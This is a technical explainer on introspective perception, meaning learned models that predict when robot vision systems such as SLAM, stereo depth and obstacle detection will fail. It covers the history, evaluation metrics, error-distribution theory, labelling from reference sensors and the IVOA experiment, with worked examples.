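# Introspective perception: models that predict when a robot's vision will fail

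## How robot vision fails and what a failure predictor does

Introspective perception pairs a robot's vision algorithm with a second, separately trained model that estimates how wrong the algorithm's output is likely to be at a given moment or in a given part of the image. With this estimate, a drone can stop instead of flying by a bad depth map, and a mapping program can leave out points it found on a glossy floor. The term came into use with *Introspective Perception* (2016), by Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, which gave a forest-flying drone such a model. The vision algorithm is the *perception function*, whether it is a neural network or hand-written geometry. The model that estimates its error is the *failure predictor*, which some papers call an introspection function or introspection model.

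### The vision tasks and their weak points

Visual odometry estimates a camera's motion from successive images. A typical program picks out hundreds of distinctive points in one image, mostly corners, finds them again in the next, and calculates the camera movement that would explain their shift. Because each estimate starts from the one before, small errors accumulate as drift. SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) builds a map while estimating the robot's position in it, so the robot can correct drift when it returns to a mapped place. SLAM's main internal check is the reprojection error, the distance in the image between where a mapped point should appear and where the program observed it. Some systems, known as direct methods, compare pixel brightness between images instead of matching corners.

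Stereo depth estimation uses two cameras side by side. A near object shifts more between the left and right images than a far one, and depth equals focal length times camera spacing divided by that shift. The same error in measuring the shift therefore causes a larger depth error for distant objects. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a one-pixel error can change the estimated distance of an object at 2 metres by about 5 centimetres and of an object at 20 metres by about 6 metres. Monocular depth estimation has only one image and cannot triangulate, so a neural network infers distance from learned cues such as perspective and apparent size. Obstacle detection uses depth or image data to decide whether the way ahead is clear. It can miss a real obstacle or report one on empty floor.

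Most of these methods assume that a surface point looks much the same in two images, stays still, and differs from its surroundings. Ordinary places violate all three assumptions. Glare saturates the sensor and hides whatever is behind it. A polished floor reflects the ceiling lamps, and a stereo matcher will place those lamps below the ground. A tracker can treat the edge of a shadow as a fixed corner, even though it moves with the sun or the person casting it. The survey *Towards Next-Generation SLAM* (2026) attributes motion blur to fast camera movement during the exposure, which stretches textures and smears the edges that matching relies on. *GSO-SLAM* (2026) reports failure cases in which severe blur made its own direct method's tracking drift, which distorted the map. White walls gave the method too few brightness changes to sample, leaving holes in the reconstruction. Repeated textures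 also cause problems because one window or floor tile matches the next equally well. *OTPL-VIO* (2026), on odometry that combines a camera with motion sensors, lists repeated patterns among its hard cases, along with abrupt lighting changes and passing pedestrians.

Performance can decline very steeply as images get worse. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) added fog, rain, lens dirt, cracks and other damage to recorded image sequences in graded amounts, then ran seven SLAM systems on the results. On one driving sequence altered to look like a foggy night, the widely used system ORB-SLAM3 had a trajectory error of 0.30 metres when visibility was 24 metres, and 28 metres when visibility was 21 metres. The fog was computed and the darkness came from an image-translation network, so the exact threshold is specific to the simulation, but a robot that waits for gradual signs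 of trouble would get little warning of a drop this sudden.

A wrong output with no such sign is a *silent failure*. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether, in reduced visibility, Tesla's driver-assistance software fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Its file on the upgraded investigation lists nine crashes, one fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* names sun glare and fog as the conditions.

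### Why the algorithm's own confidence is not enough

Many perception functions already attach a measure of certainty to their answers, such as a detection score or a variance for each depth value. This *output confidence* takes almost no extra work to use, but it usually rests on the same assumptions as the answer. *Introspective perception for mobile robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) gives the example of SLAM, where a standard formula, the Cramér-Rao bound, sets a lower limit on the uncertainty of the estimated position. The formula assumes that the program has matched every point correctly. When a repeated pattern causes false matches, the stated uncertainty stays small while the real error grows.

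Engineers have also written health checks by hand, for instance on the density of trackable points. These catch the failures their designers thought of, but can miss others. In an experiment by Hefny and colleagues, a check for short tracks would have missed a failure caused by simulated dirt on the lens. The dirt cut the average number of matched points in an indoor sequence from 207 to 115. Under the heaviest soiling, ORB-SLAM3's trajectory error was nearly six times its clean value, but the average track length rose from 106 frames to 121, probably because the dirt happened to cover regions with weaker points.

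A failure predictor learns from examples how perception errors relate to the robot's situation. Its training set pairs each input with a measurement of the perception function's error on that input. The measurement often comes from a *reference sensor*, a more accurate instrument, such as a lidar, that the robot carries during data collection. An *input-based* predictor uses the raw camera data. An *activation-based* predictor uses the internal feature values of the vision network it monitors, so it requires a network whose internals can be inspected. Both kinds can learn patterns that nobody specified, but they can also be wrong, especially under *distribution shift*, when the robot encounters data unlike the data in the training set.

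Predicting failure is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs, because an image's novelty doesn't determine whether the vision system will get it wrong. A common detector for unfamiliar inputs is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If the network has trained only on offices, it rebuilds a forest badly, and the large error marks the forest as new. Such a detector would not flag a glass door that a delivery robot passes every morning, even if the robot gets the door's depth wrong every time. It would flag a brick courtyard as new to a robot that has seen only corridors, even though the courtyard's many sharp corners can make visual odometry work better than it did indoors.

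The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty covers some of the same failures. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. Rabiee and Biswas give the examples of estimating the depth of a shadowed part of a scene and telling apart flower species that look alike. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's inability to explain its input, as when a segmentation network (one that labels every pixel with a category) trained only on outdoor images is given an indoor one. Autoencoders and related models can detect inputs that cause epistemic uncertainty but, as Rabiee and Biswas point out, they do not capture aleatoric uncertainty, which no improvement to the perception function will remove.

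Whether an error is epistemic or due to missing information depends on which perception function one has in mind. A blank wall seems to lack information, since a stereo matcher has nothing to match, but Rabiee and Biswas count textureless objects as epistemic because the stereo algorithm's assumptions fail there. Presumably another algorithm could fill in the wall from its edges. A failure predictor does not need to make this distinction, because its labels record total error whatever the cause.

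Two standard methods estimate a neural network's uncertainty without training a separate predictor, and both serve as comparisons throughout the literature. An *ensemble* consists of several networks with the same design and task, each trained from a different random start. If five depth networks put a wall at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0 metres, the small spread suggests a reliable answer. If they put it at 0.9, 1.2, 2.0, 3.5 and 4.1 metres, the large spread suggests an unreliable one. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar spread from a single network by running it many times on one image, each time with a different random set of units switched off. Both methods capture uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data fairly well, since the data does not constrain the networks' outputs in situations it never covered. However, networks trained on the same images can agree on the same wrong answer.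 Five networks or five passes also take roughly five times the computation of one, which is a serious problem on a small drone.

How the robot responds to a warning is a separate choice. Ruggieri and Pugnana, who survey machine-learning methods of this kind, distinguish four responses: withholding the output, handing the case to another model, handing it to a human expert, and reporting the uncertainty to the user. A robot can also move its camera and look again, which a medical classifier cannot do.

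### From mine robots to ALERT

Daftry and colleagues trace introspection in robotics to Morris's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*. Morris, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with robots that explored and mapped mines and other underground spaces, some flooded or full of smoke. He argued that such a robot must assess itself as well as its surroundings, because hardware fails and software relies on assumptions that do not hold underground. His framework modelled and monitored the robot's computational state and operating modes. It covered more than vision and was quite different from a model that predicts image-processing errors.

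In 2013 Grimmett, Paul and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers for driving in *Knowing When We Don't Know*. At the time, robotics researchers judged classifiers mostly by precision and recall. For a traffic-light detector, precision is the share of reported lights that are real, and recall is the share of real lights that the detector reports. Neither measures how certain the classifier was when it made mistakes, and a car needs that information if it is to slow down or ask for help when in doubt.

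The group trained five classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, and all five did so almost perfectly. The group then tested them on other types of sign, which the classifiers had to assign to one of the two known categories, and measured the entropy of the answers on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even split). Across five unfamiliar sign types, a boosted-tree classifier's average entropy ranged from 0.007 to 0.021. An entropy of 0.015 corresponds to about 99.9% confidence in one answer, even though both available answers are wrong. A Gaussian process classifier's average entropy ranged from 0.26 to 0.80.

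The reason is that boosted trees and support vector machines settle on a single boundary between the categories, while a Gaussian process averages over all the boundaries that fit the training examples, weighted by plausibility. Far from those examples the boundaries disagree, so the average moves toward an even split. Ensembles work on the same principle. The Gaussian process's advantage varied by sign type, and on one of the five a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel performed almost the same (0.255 against 0.259). In a further test on traffic lights filmed in Paris, the Gaussian process made about as many mistakes as the other methods but was less certain when it made them. However, it was also uncertain about many of its correct answers.

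The methods above improve output confidence. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) instead judges the input, because an image may be recognisably difficult even when nobody can tell what the right answer is. Its method, ALERT, starts by running the vision system on images with known answers and recording its accuracy on each. It describes every image by 14 generic features, such as colour, texture, histograms of edge directions and a coarse summary of the scene layout, and trains a support vector machine to predict accuracy from them. The support vector machine is a classifier if the system is simply right or wrong, and a regressor if accuracy is a matter of degree. On a new image ALERT needs only the features, so it can reject an image on which it predicts failure before the more computationally demanding vision system runs. Because ALERT requires no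 access to the system's workings, buyers can train it on failures from their own surroundings, which the designer may never have seen.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 14 features for three different applications. The first was segmentation, on outdoor pictures from a ground robot and on a public benchmark of everyday photographs. The second was estimating vanishing points in 301 indoor scenes, and the camera's focal length and rotation in a set of bedroom and living-room pictures. The third was predicting how memorable a photograph is. They trained on half the images and tested on the rest. ALERT flagged robot pictures with strong shadows or bad exposure. It rated room pictures lower when the room's three main directions were hard to make out, for instance because the ceiling was out of frame.

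ALERT consistently predicted failure better than chance. When the vision system naturally produced a confidence score with its output, that score often predicted failure better than ALERT did. Adding the two scores together worked better than using either alone. This is probably the most useful finding in the paper. The input and the system's own signals each carried information that the other lacked, which is a reason to use both rather than choose between them.

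Zhang and colleagues also address an objection to the whole field, that if a model can learn to predict a system's mistakes, the same knowledge should be used to stop the system making them. They answer that many vision systems are not learned, so they cannot be retrained. Knowing that a segmentation is wrong also does little to identify the right one among an astronomical number of alternatives. And a system that labels small patches may have no way to use a feature of the whole image, such as poor exposure. Their results do give the objection a little support, because ALERT helped less with the memorability system, which had trained on many of the same features.

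The last experiment tested classifiers that recognize attributes, such as "wearing sunglasses", in pictures of animals, faces, scenes and objects. The pictures came from categories absent from the classifiers' training. ALERT predicted failure better than output confidence did on most of the four datasets, and discarding the attributes it flagged in each image improved recognition of new categories on all four. These results don't quite show that predicting failure from the image works better than using output confidence, because ALERT's features here were the outputs of all the attribute classifiers instead of generic image features.

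### Scoring a failure predictor

Failure predictors can be evaluated with the usual measures, precision and recall, where the thing to detect is a failure of the perception function. Precision is the share of alarms that were real failures, and recall is the share of failures that raised an alarm. Both depend on the alarm threshold, and lowering it generally increases recall but reduces precision.

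Suppose ten frames have errors of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 8 and 8, and an error of 4 or more counts as a failure, so three frames are failures. A predictor ranks an 8 as riskiest, followed by a 2, the other 8, the 4 and the remaining six frames. If it raises alarms on the top two frames, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/3.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten frames give 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a failure and a success. The predictor ranks two of these pairs incorrectly, because it gives a success with error 2 a higher risk score than one of the failures with error 8 and the failure with error 4. Its AUROC is therefore 19/21, or about 0.90.

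The false-alarm rate at 95% recall is the share of successes that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of failures. With three failures, the predictor must catch all three, which takes alarms on the four highest-scoring frames. One of the seven successes therefore raises a false alarm, a rate of 14%. When failures are rare, a low false-alarm rate can make a predictor look better than it is. If 1% of 10,000 frames are failures, a predictor with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate raises 95 true alarms and 990 false ones. Its precision is about 9%, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop unnecessarily about ten times out of eleven.

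The *rejection curve* plots the mean error of the remaining outputs against the share discarded as unreliable. Unlike the scores above, it distinguishes an error of 4 from an error of 8 when both count as failures. Zhang and colleagues drew a version with accuracy on the vertical axis and the share of images for which the system still gives an answer on the horizontal axis.

The ten frames have a mean error of 3.0. A perfect predictor that may drop two frames drops both 8s and leaves a mean of 1.75. A predictor that guesses leaves 3.0 on average, however many frames it drops. The predictor above drops an 8 and a 2 and leaves 2.5, which is 40% of the perfect predictor's improvement. If it may drop four frames, it drops both 8s, the 4 and a 2, as the perfect predictor would, and both leave 1.33. Comparing predictors at a single point on the curve can therefore mislead, and papers often report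 the area under the curve instead. That area needs to be compared with the areas for the perfect and random predictors, because almost any sensible predictor will produce a steep drop in error if the vision system makes a few enormous errors.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a score that gives one point for a right answer, subtracts half a point for a wrong one, and gives nothing for no answer. They report that ALERT earned some systems up to seven times the points they got by always answering. That figure is hard to reconcile with the settings they describe, so the paper's accuracy curves are safer evidence. If 65% of answers are right, as the paper specifies, always answering earns 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475 points per image, and perfect abstention could earn no more than 0.65.

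Negative log likelihood applies to predictors that output a full error distribution, not just a risk score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the predictor gave to the error that occurred, so lower is better. For a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, an error e scores ln σ + ½ ln 2π + e²/2σ². An error of 8 scores 32.9 if the predicted σ was 1, but only 3.5 if it was 8. Predicting a large σ everywhere doesn't guarantee a good score, because an error of 1 scores 3.0 with a σ of 8 but 1.4 with a σ of 1. Because the error is squared, a few badly overconfident predictions can dominate the average. A predictor can rank every frame perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 and an ideal rejection curve, and still score badly because every σ it predicts is ten times too small.

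## The theory: predicting an error distribution from sensor data

A robot that combines several position estimates, or plans a path past an uncertain obstacle, needs an estimate of how large the vision error might be and how likely each size is, not just a warning. Rabiee and Biswas therefore define a failure predictor as a model that outputs a probability distribution over errors.

### The perception function and its error

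They write the perception function as F, with

x̂ₜ = F(zₜ, ŷₜ₋₁).

Here zₜ is the sensor data at time t, x̂ₜ is F's estimate, and ŷₜ₋₁ holds any earlier estimates that F relies on. A hat marks an estimate, and the same letter without a hat is the true value. In their example, F tracks pedestrians, zₜ is the camera image, and ŷₜ₋₁ contains the boxes a detector drew around people and F's previous estimates of their positions. A function that uses only sensor data has no ŷ.

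The estimate is the true state combined with an error, and the error is a random draw:

x̂ₜ = xₜ ⊕ δxₜ, with δxₜ ~ φ(zₜ, yₜ₋₁).

The operator ⊕ is ordinary addition for a distance, but for a camera pose, which includes a rotation, it means applying one movement after another. The error distribution φ depends on the input. This is the main difference from common practice, which assumes one fixed distribution, often a Gaussian. A stereo matcher might typically be 3 centimetres off in front of a brick wall and 2 metres off in front of a mirror, so no single error bar suits both.

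The failure predictor comes in through a higher-order function I, meaning a function that takes another function as its input. Applied to F, it returns a function that takes F's inputs and outputs an estimate of the error distribution:

φ̂ = I(F)[zₜ, ŷₜ₋₁].

In practice, applying I to F means running F on a lot of data, recording its errors and training a network on them, without examining F's code. The two formulas also differ slightly, because the true distribution depends on the true y and the predictor receives only the estimate ŷ. For example, if the pedestrian detector misses someone, the tracker's failure predictor gets the same incomplete list as the tracker, although it also has the image.

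### Why the usual formula is overconfident

An engineer with a mathematical model of the sensor noise can calculate an uncertainty without training anything. The usual tool is the Cramér-Rao bound, by which the covariance of an unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls away from the true value. *OASIS* (2023) explains that in SLAM, the total information is the sum of the contributions of individual observations. Every matched point therefore tightens the bound, even if the match is wrong.

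Suppose a robot estimates its position along a corridor from 100 points, each giving the position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The bound puts the uncertainty of the estimate at 10/√100 = 1 centimetre. If 20 of the points are on a locker that the program has confused with an identical one a metre further along, a least-squares estimate will be off by about 20 centimetres, because it averages all 100 points. That is twenty times the stated uncertainty. With 400 points and the same share of false matches, the stated uncertainty drops to half a centimetre, but the error is still about 20 centimetres.

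Nguyen, Turton and Meyer (2026), in *Moment-Matching Probabilistic Data Association for Optimization-Based SLAM*, trace the problem to the standard practice of assigning each observation to one landmark as if the assignment were certain. Squaring the discrepancies makes the problem worse, because a few gross mismatches can then dominate the solution. *riMESA* (2026), which studies robots that build a map together, treats false matches as inevitable if the robots operate long enough, because different places can look alike.

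Statisticians have a version of the bound for wrong models. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) traces its foundations to a 1967 result by Huber. When the model is wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a *pseudo-true* value, the one that brings the assumed model closest to the real distribution of the data. The covariance around that value is A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where A is the average curvature of the assumed log-likelihood and B is the average square of its slope. If the model is right, A equals B and this expression reduces to the ordinary bound.

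In the corridor, the pseudo-true position is 20 centimetres from the true one. If each point independently has a 20% chance of a false match, the corrected formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres around the pseudo-true position. That is four times the naive figure, but it still misses most of the error because it measures scatter around the wrong place. Khatib, Harel and colleagues (2026) also note in *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* that the averages in A and B are taken over the real distribution of the data. The engineer would therefore need to know how false matches behave before using the formula.

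The clearest measurements come from lidar. Iterative closest point (ICP) aligns two sets of 3D points by pairing each point with its nearest neighbour, moving one set to reduce the distances, and pairing again. *On the Covariance of ICP-based Scan-matching Techniques* (Bonnabel, Barczyk and Goulette, 2014) showed that formulas that ignore the re-pairing give "completely erroneous covariances" for basic ICP, but proved them valid for a version that measures distances to surfaces instead of points. *CELLO-3D* (Landry, Pomerleau and Giguère, 2018) then tested the surface version on simulated data with increasing sensor noise. The actual spread of the alignments rose dramatically, while the formula's estimate rose slowly. The paper attributes the difference to noise changing which points are paired.

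SLAM programs use outlier rejection to discard matches that disagree with the majority, which would probably catch the locker. But Rabiee and Biswas point out that most catastrophic failures happen where the majority of matches are unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues instead weight all the candidate matches by probability and widen the uncertainty accordingly, which improved localization in preliminary numerical tests. Their model needs a detection probability and an expected number of false detections, both of which presumably change with the scene. An error distribution learned from data can capture that dependence.

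### The training objective

The predictor is a network with weights θ. Training looks for the weights that bring its output closest to the recorded errors, Ψ = {ψ₁, …, ψ_N}, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD):

θ* = argmin_θ KLD(I_θ(F)[z, ŷ], Ψ).

The divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. If p is the recorded frequency of each outcome and q is its predicted probability, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outcomes, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. If F makes a large error on 20% of dim images, a predictor that gives large errors a 20% probability scores 0. An uninformed guess of 50% scores 0.19, and an overconfident prediction of 1% scores 0.43.

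The divergence isn't symmetric, and the paper's formula lists the predicted distribution first but doesn't specify the direction of the calculation. Swapping p and q makes the divergence infinite if the predictor gives any probability to an error that is absent from the records, so the version in the example is surely the workable one. Minimizing that version amounts to minimizing the average negative log likelihood.

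Each image usually occurs only once in the data, with one error, and one error gives little information about a distribution. The network therefore has to pool similar images, so the distribution it outputs is the mix of errors among images that it processes in much the same way.

Rabiee and Biswas simplify the objective in their own systems. Their stereo obstacle predictor outputs probabilities for a few classes of error. The predictor in IV-SLAM, their SLAM system, estimates the size of the reprojection error for each part of the image and trains on squared error. Minimizing squared error is equivalent to minimizing the divergence only for a Gaussian of fixed width, so this network learns the average size of the error rather than its distribution.

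### Labels from a reference sensor

Labelling errors by hand is slow, and the resulting predictor is accurate only in the kinds of places that people have labelled. Rabiee and Biswas instead use redundancy in the robot's data. If the robot has a more accurate sensor, a second perception function F′ can process that sensor's readings, and the difference between the two estimates, x̂ₜ ⊖ x̂′ₜ, serves as a sample of F's error. For example, if F estimates from stereo images that a wall is 3.4 metres away and F′ estimates 2.9 metres from lidar, the label is +0.5 metres. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor.

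F′ can also be a slower method that runs offline on the same camera images. Rabiee and Biswas suggest structure from motion, which reconstructs a scene from many overlapping pictures, or a neural radiance field, a network fitted to reproduce a scene from any viewpoint.

The labels are accurate only when the reference is. If the lidar is wrong and the cameras are right, the predictor trains on a failure that never happened. Errors that both sensors share are more dangerous because they hide real failures. Suppose a glass door stands 2 metres away with a wall 4 metres behind it. The stereo cameras report 6.1 metres, and the lidar, whose beam passes through the glass, reports 6.0. The label records an error of 0.1 metres when the true error is 4.1, so the glass door enters the training set as an example of good performance.

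An offline method that uses the same cameras is more prone to this. A reflection in a polished floor keeps the correct perspective from every viewpoint, so a reconstruction from a hundred pictures may place reflected ceiling lamps below the floor, just as a stereo matcher does.

A timing mismatch between the sensors causes a different kind of false label. If the robot turns at 60 degrees per second and the two sensors' clocks differ by 30 milliseconds, their readings are 1.8 degrees apart. At 3 metres that is about 9 centimetres, enough for one sensor's reading of the edge of a post to be compared with the other's reading of the wall behind it, giving a false error of several metres.

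### Labels from consistency over time

The other labelling rule uses the fact that a program which keeps refining its estimates can usually describe a past moment better later on. Let H be the transformation that carries the state of the world forward from an earlier time to time t. The label is the difference between the fresh estimate at time t and the revised estimate of the earlier state, carried forward by H:

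x̂ₜ ⊖ H(x̂ᵗₜ₋δ),

where the raised t shows that the program made this estimate of the earlier state at time t. Suppose a robot's latest image puts a post 3.6 metres away. Using every view so far, the program now calculates that the post was 5.0 metres away two seconds ago, and the robot has since driven 2.0 metres towards it. The post should be 3.0 metres away, so the label is +0.6 metres. In SLAM the same comparison gives the reprojection error of each tracked point.

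This rule does not detect errors that persist. If the calibration file overstates the spacing between the cameras by 5%, every distance comes out 5% too long, including the robot's estimate of how far it has driven. A post at 10 metres appears at 10.5. After the robot advances 4 metres, which the program measures as 4.2, the post appears at 6.3. The label is zero because 10.5 − 4.2 = 6.3, but the post is actually 6 metres away, so the estimate is off by 30 centimetres.

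Moving objects produce the opposite mistake if H assumes a static world. A pedestrian who walks 3 metres towards a parked robot gets a label of −3 metres even when the cameras measured the distance correctly. This label is false for an obstacle detector but still useful for SLAM, because a walking person is a bad landmark.

The most serious problem arises when misleading points outnumber reliable ones. For example, a robot's camera might see 100 trackable points, 80 of them on the edge of the robot's own shadow. The shadow moves with the robot, so the motion estimate that best fits most of the points is that the robot has hardly moved. The shadow points then get small errors and the 20 reliable points get large ones, which reverses the labels.

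Rabiee and Biswas guard against this in IV-SLAM by checking the estimated camera motion against a lidar-based SLAM system, with a statistical test at the 5% level. They say that consistency over time makes high-fidelity sensors unnecessary, but their implementation used one to vet the labels. The check presumably also removes many of the moments when vision failed worst. They argue that the predictor can learn the same thing from small errors, which are common. A few bad points on the shadow do little harm when the rest of the scene is sound, and a predictor that has learned to expect errors there can help when the shadow fills the view. That seems right for failures that build up from many small errors, but less so for a failure with no milder form.

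### Whether the predictor shares the network's blind spots

When F is a neural network, both it and the predictor are learned and receive the same image, so the predictor may fail wherever F fails. Rabiee and Biswas raise this objection and reply that the two tasks differ. An image can be too dark for reliable depth estimation but still easy to recognise as too dark. They describe the predictor's task as estimating F's aleatoric uncertainty, the part that more training data for F would not remove.

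The dark image is a fair example, but the reply doesn't fit their definition. The distribution φ covers the whole error, and so do the labels. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, a method that also trains a second model on the errors of a first, give the decomposition. If the right answer for a given input has mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of an estimate f is

σ² + (f − μ)².

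Only σ² is aleatoric. The rest is F's own systematic error, which better training could reduce. Suppose a depth network that has never trained on snow estimates, on average, that snowy kerbs 2 metres away are 3 metres away, and its estimates have an unavoidable standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The expected squared error is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 square metres, so a good predictor of squared error will output 1.01, of which only 0.01 is aleatoric. Lahlou and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise to isolate the epistemic part, but Rabiee and Biswas do not separate the two.

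So the reply understates what the method can do and doesn't answer the harder half of the objection. Whether the predictor catches the snow error depends on its training data. If robots logged snowy kerbs with a lidar after F's training ended, the predictor has examples of the mistake F makes, and sharing an input with F does no harm. If neither model has trained on snow, we have no reason to expect a warning.

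Training both models on the same images is risky too, because F's errors are unusually small on images it has already fitted. Lahlou and colleagues warn that a predictor trained on such errors will generally underestimate uncertainty. Rabiee and Biswas trained both GA-Net, a learned stereo network, and its predictor on the same part of a simulated city's data.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what a second model can add to a classifier. If a classifier gives a 90% probability that the floor ahead is clear, and that probability is right, its expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose that glossy floors are clear only 60% of the time when the classifier gives 90%. The expected error on those floors is then 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If a second model correctly predicts 0.33 there, its prediction shows that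 the classifier's probabilities are wrong on those images. Engineers could use that prediction to change the classifier's answer to 60%, which would cut the expected error to 0.24.

Gollakota and colleagues show that if a predictor improves on a classifier's estimate of its own loss by α in mean squared error, the predictor's output exposes a calibration fault of at least α/2. Conversely, a fault of size β (weighted by how much the loss depends on the true label) makes a gain of at least β² possible. In their experiments on bank-customer data, predictors gained almost nothing over classifiers that were already well calibrated.

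This strengthens an objection Zhang and colleagues faced over ALERT, that knowledge of a system's mistakes should be used to fix the system. If a classifier outputs its own probabilities, a useful failure predictor is evidence that the classifier could be better. The theorem applies less to a hand-written stereo matcher, which may not produce an estimate of its own reliability for a predictor to improve on. The theorem also allows for a predictor to help a lot at a site where the classifier is badly calibrated because it was trained elsewhere.

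The result also affects the choice between images and activations. F computes its activations from the image, so they contain no information that the image lacks. A small predictor may still do better with activations than with the image, because F has already done much of the processing. Extra information has to come from outside F, such as from a different sensor or a network trained on other data.

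### New places and new versions of F

Rabiee and Biswas accept that their predictor can be wrong on data unlike its training data. They argue that labelling data without people "ensures that the occurrence of OOD [out-of-distribution] observations is minimized", because the robots can easily collect data everywhere they work. This is plausible for a delivery robot that has driven the same corridors for months. But on its first day in a new building, the robot has no local data, and that is probably when a warning is most valuable.

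Rare hazards are a problem even in familiar buildings. If a hazard turns up on average once in 1,000 hours of driving, 200 hours of logs have an 82% chance of containing no example. Labels can also be missing however long the robot drives, because the stereo obstacle system collects them only where its depth camera is available. Rabiee and Biswas give indoors as the example. Easy labelling makes unfamiliar data rarer, but the remaining cases may still be harmful.

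Local data may not always be necessary, however. *MAC-I²* (2026) derives the uncertainty of a camera's estimated motion from a learned uncertainty for each visual feature. The model was trained only on synthetic images. Without fine-tuning, its predicted uncertainty closely followed the actual error on EuRoC, a set of real drone recordings. This result covers only one dataset and one task, but it suggests that some causes of error look similar enough across environments for a predictor to learn them in simulation.

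Changing F creates a different problem, because the predictor's training labels are F's errors. After engineers retrain or replace F, the same image can produce a different error, but the old predictor still predicts the errors of the previous F. If the new F has learned to handle snow, the predictor raises false alarms in snow. It is more dangerous if F has become worse at night while learning about snow, because the predictor may miss the new failures.

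Rabiee and Biswas consider it reasonable to assume that small updates to F leave its errors much the same, so fine-tuning the existing predictor is enough. However, engineers usually choose new training data to fix F's worst errors, and Lahlou and colleagues observe that a large error at an input typically shrinks greatly once that input is added to the training set. Even a small update can therefore change F's errors most in the situations the predictor had learned to flag.

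Relabelling doesn't have to require new driving, because the stored images and reference readings remain valid. Engineers can run the new F over the old logs and subtract again, but they have to leave out the images F has just trained on, since its errors on those are now smaller than they would be on new images. Lahlou and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the current model's error on each new example before adding it to the training set.

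## Tests against a better sensor: obstacle detection and depth estimation

A reference sensor can provide both the training labels and the test answers for a failure predictor. Researchers drive a robot with the camera and the reference sensor running and record where the two disagree. They then check whether the predictor, using only the camera, anticipates the disagreements on drives not used in training. This test takes little effort and can cover millions of image regions, but it measures agreement with the reference sensor and doesn't consider the robot's behaviour.

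### IVOA: stereo obstacle detection checked by a Kinect

An early example is *IVOA* (Introspective Vision for Obstacle Avoidance), in which Rabiee and Biswas (2019) fitted a small wheeled robot with two cameras and a Kinect depth camera. Earlier predictors such as ALERT gave a whole image one score, but IVOA predicts which part of the image will cause a failure and what kind of failure it will be. The detector can report an obstacle that isn't there (a false positive), which makes the robot stop or detour needlessly, or miss a real one (a false negative), which can cause a collision.

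The perception function was a stereo obstacle detector called JPP-C, which checks selected points in space instead of computing a full depth map. It calculates where each point would appear in the left and right images and compares the images at those two locations. If they match, there is probably a surface at that point.

The labelling program works through a grid of points on the ground ahead. Suppose one of them is 1.5 metres away, on a wet tile that reflects a ceiling lamp. The program first queries the stereo detector about whether the ground within 10 centimetres of the point is free. The reflected lamp seems to lie below the floor, so the detector reports an obstacle, in this case a hole. The program then makes the same query of the Kinect's depth readings, which show free ground. Next it calculates where the point appears in the left image, say 430 pixels from the left edge and 410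 from the top, and cuts out the surrounding patch of 100 by 100 pixels. Because only the stereo detector reported an obstacle, the patch gets the label "false positive". The full rule is:

| | Kinect: free | Kinect: obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Stereo: free** | true negative | false negative |
| **Stereo: obstacle** | false positive | true positive |

These labels record disagreement about free space rather than errors in distance. If the stereo detector puts a wall 30 centimetres too far away, only the grid points close to the wall get a failure label.

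The predictor is a convolutional network with the layout of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It takes overlapping patches from the left image, 20 pixels apart, and outputs a probability for each of the four classes. Since it never receives the right image, it cannot detect a fault confined to that side, such as dirt on the right lens. The predictor also uses Monte Carlo dropout, which processes each patch 20 times with half the units in two layers switched off each time. The average output is the prediction, and the variance measures the predictor's uncertainty. After some smoothing, the final output is the most likely class wherever the variance is below a threshold.

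Rabiee and Biswas drove the robot by joystick for more than 1.4 kilometres, through several buildings with tiled and carpeted floors and over wet and dry asphalt, concrete and tile outdoors. They collected about 120,000 frames and 6 million patches. At 30 frames a second, that is little more than an hour of driving, and the examples are far from independent because the robot moved on average only about a centimetre between frames.

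On the test drives, the predictor named the right class about 90% of the time, averaged over the four classes so that failures counted as much as the other outcomes. When Rabiee and Biswas kept only the 70% of patches with the lowest variance, accuracy rose above 96%. The filter removed roughly the same share of each class, so the gain did not come from discarding failures. However, it leaves 30% of the patches unclassified, and a robot still has to drive over or around that ground. The class average also doesn't show how many alarms would be false in normal driving, where failures are presumably much rarer than successes.

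When the predictor missed a failure, it still correctly detected that an obstacle was there. In effect, the network had learned to find obstacles in a single image, using the Kinect's data as supervision. A prediction of "false positive" implies that the ground is free whatever the stereo detector reports, so the robot could let the predictor overrule the detector. This is a stronger form of the objection to ALERT, that anyone who can predict a system's mistakes should correct them. Rabiee and Biswas prefer to keep stereo geometry as the main method and use the learned network only to predict its failures. They expect this design to be more robust in places the robot has not visited.

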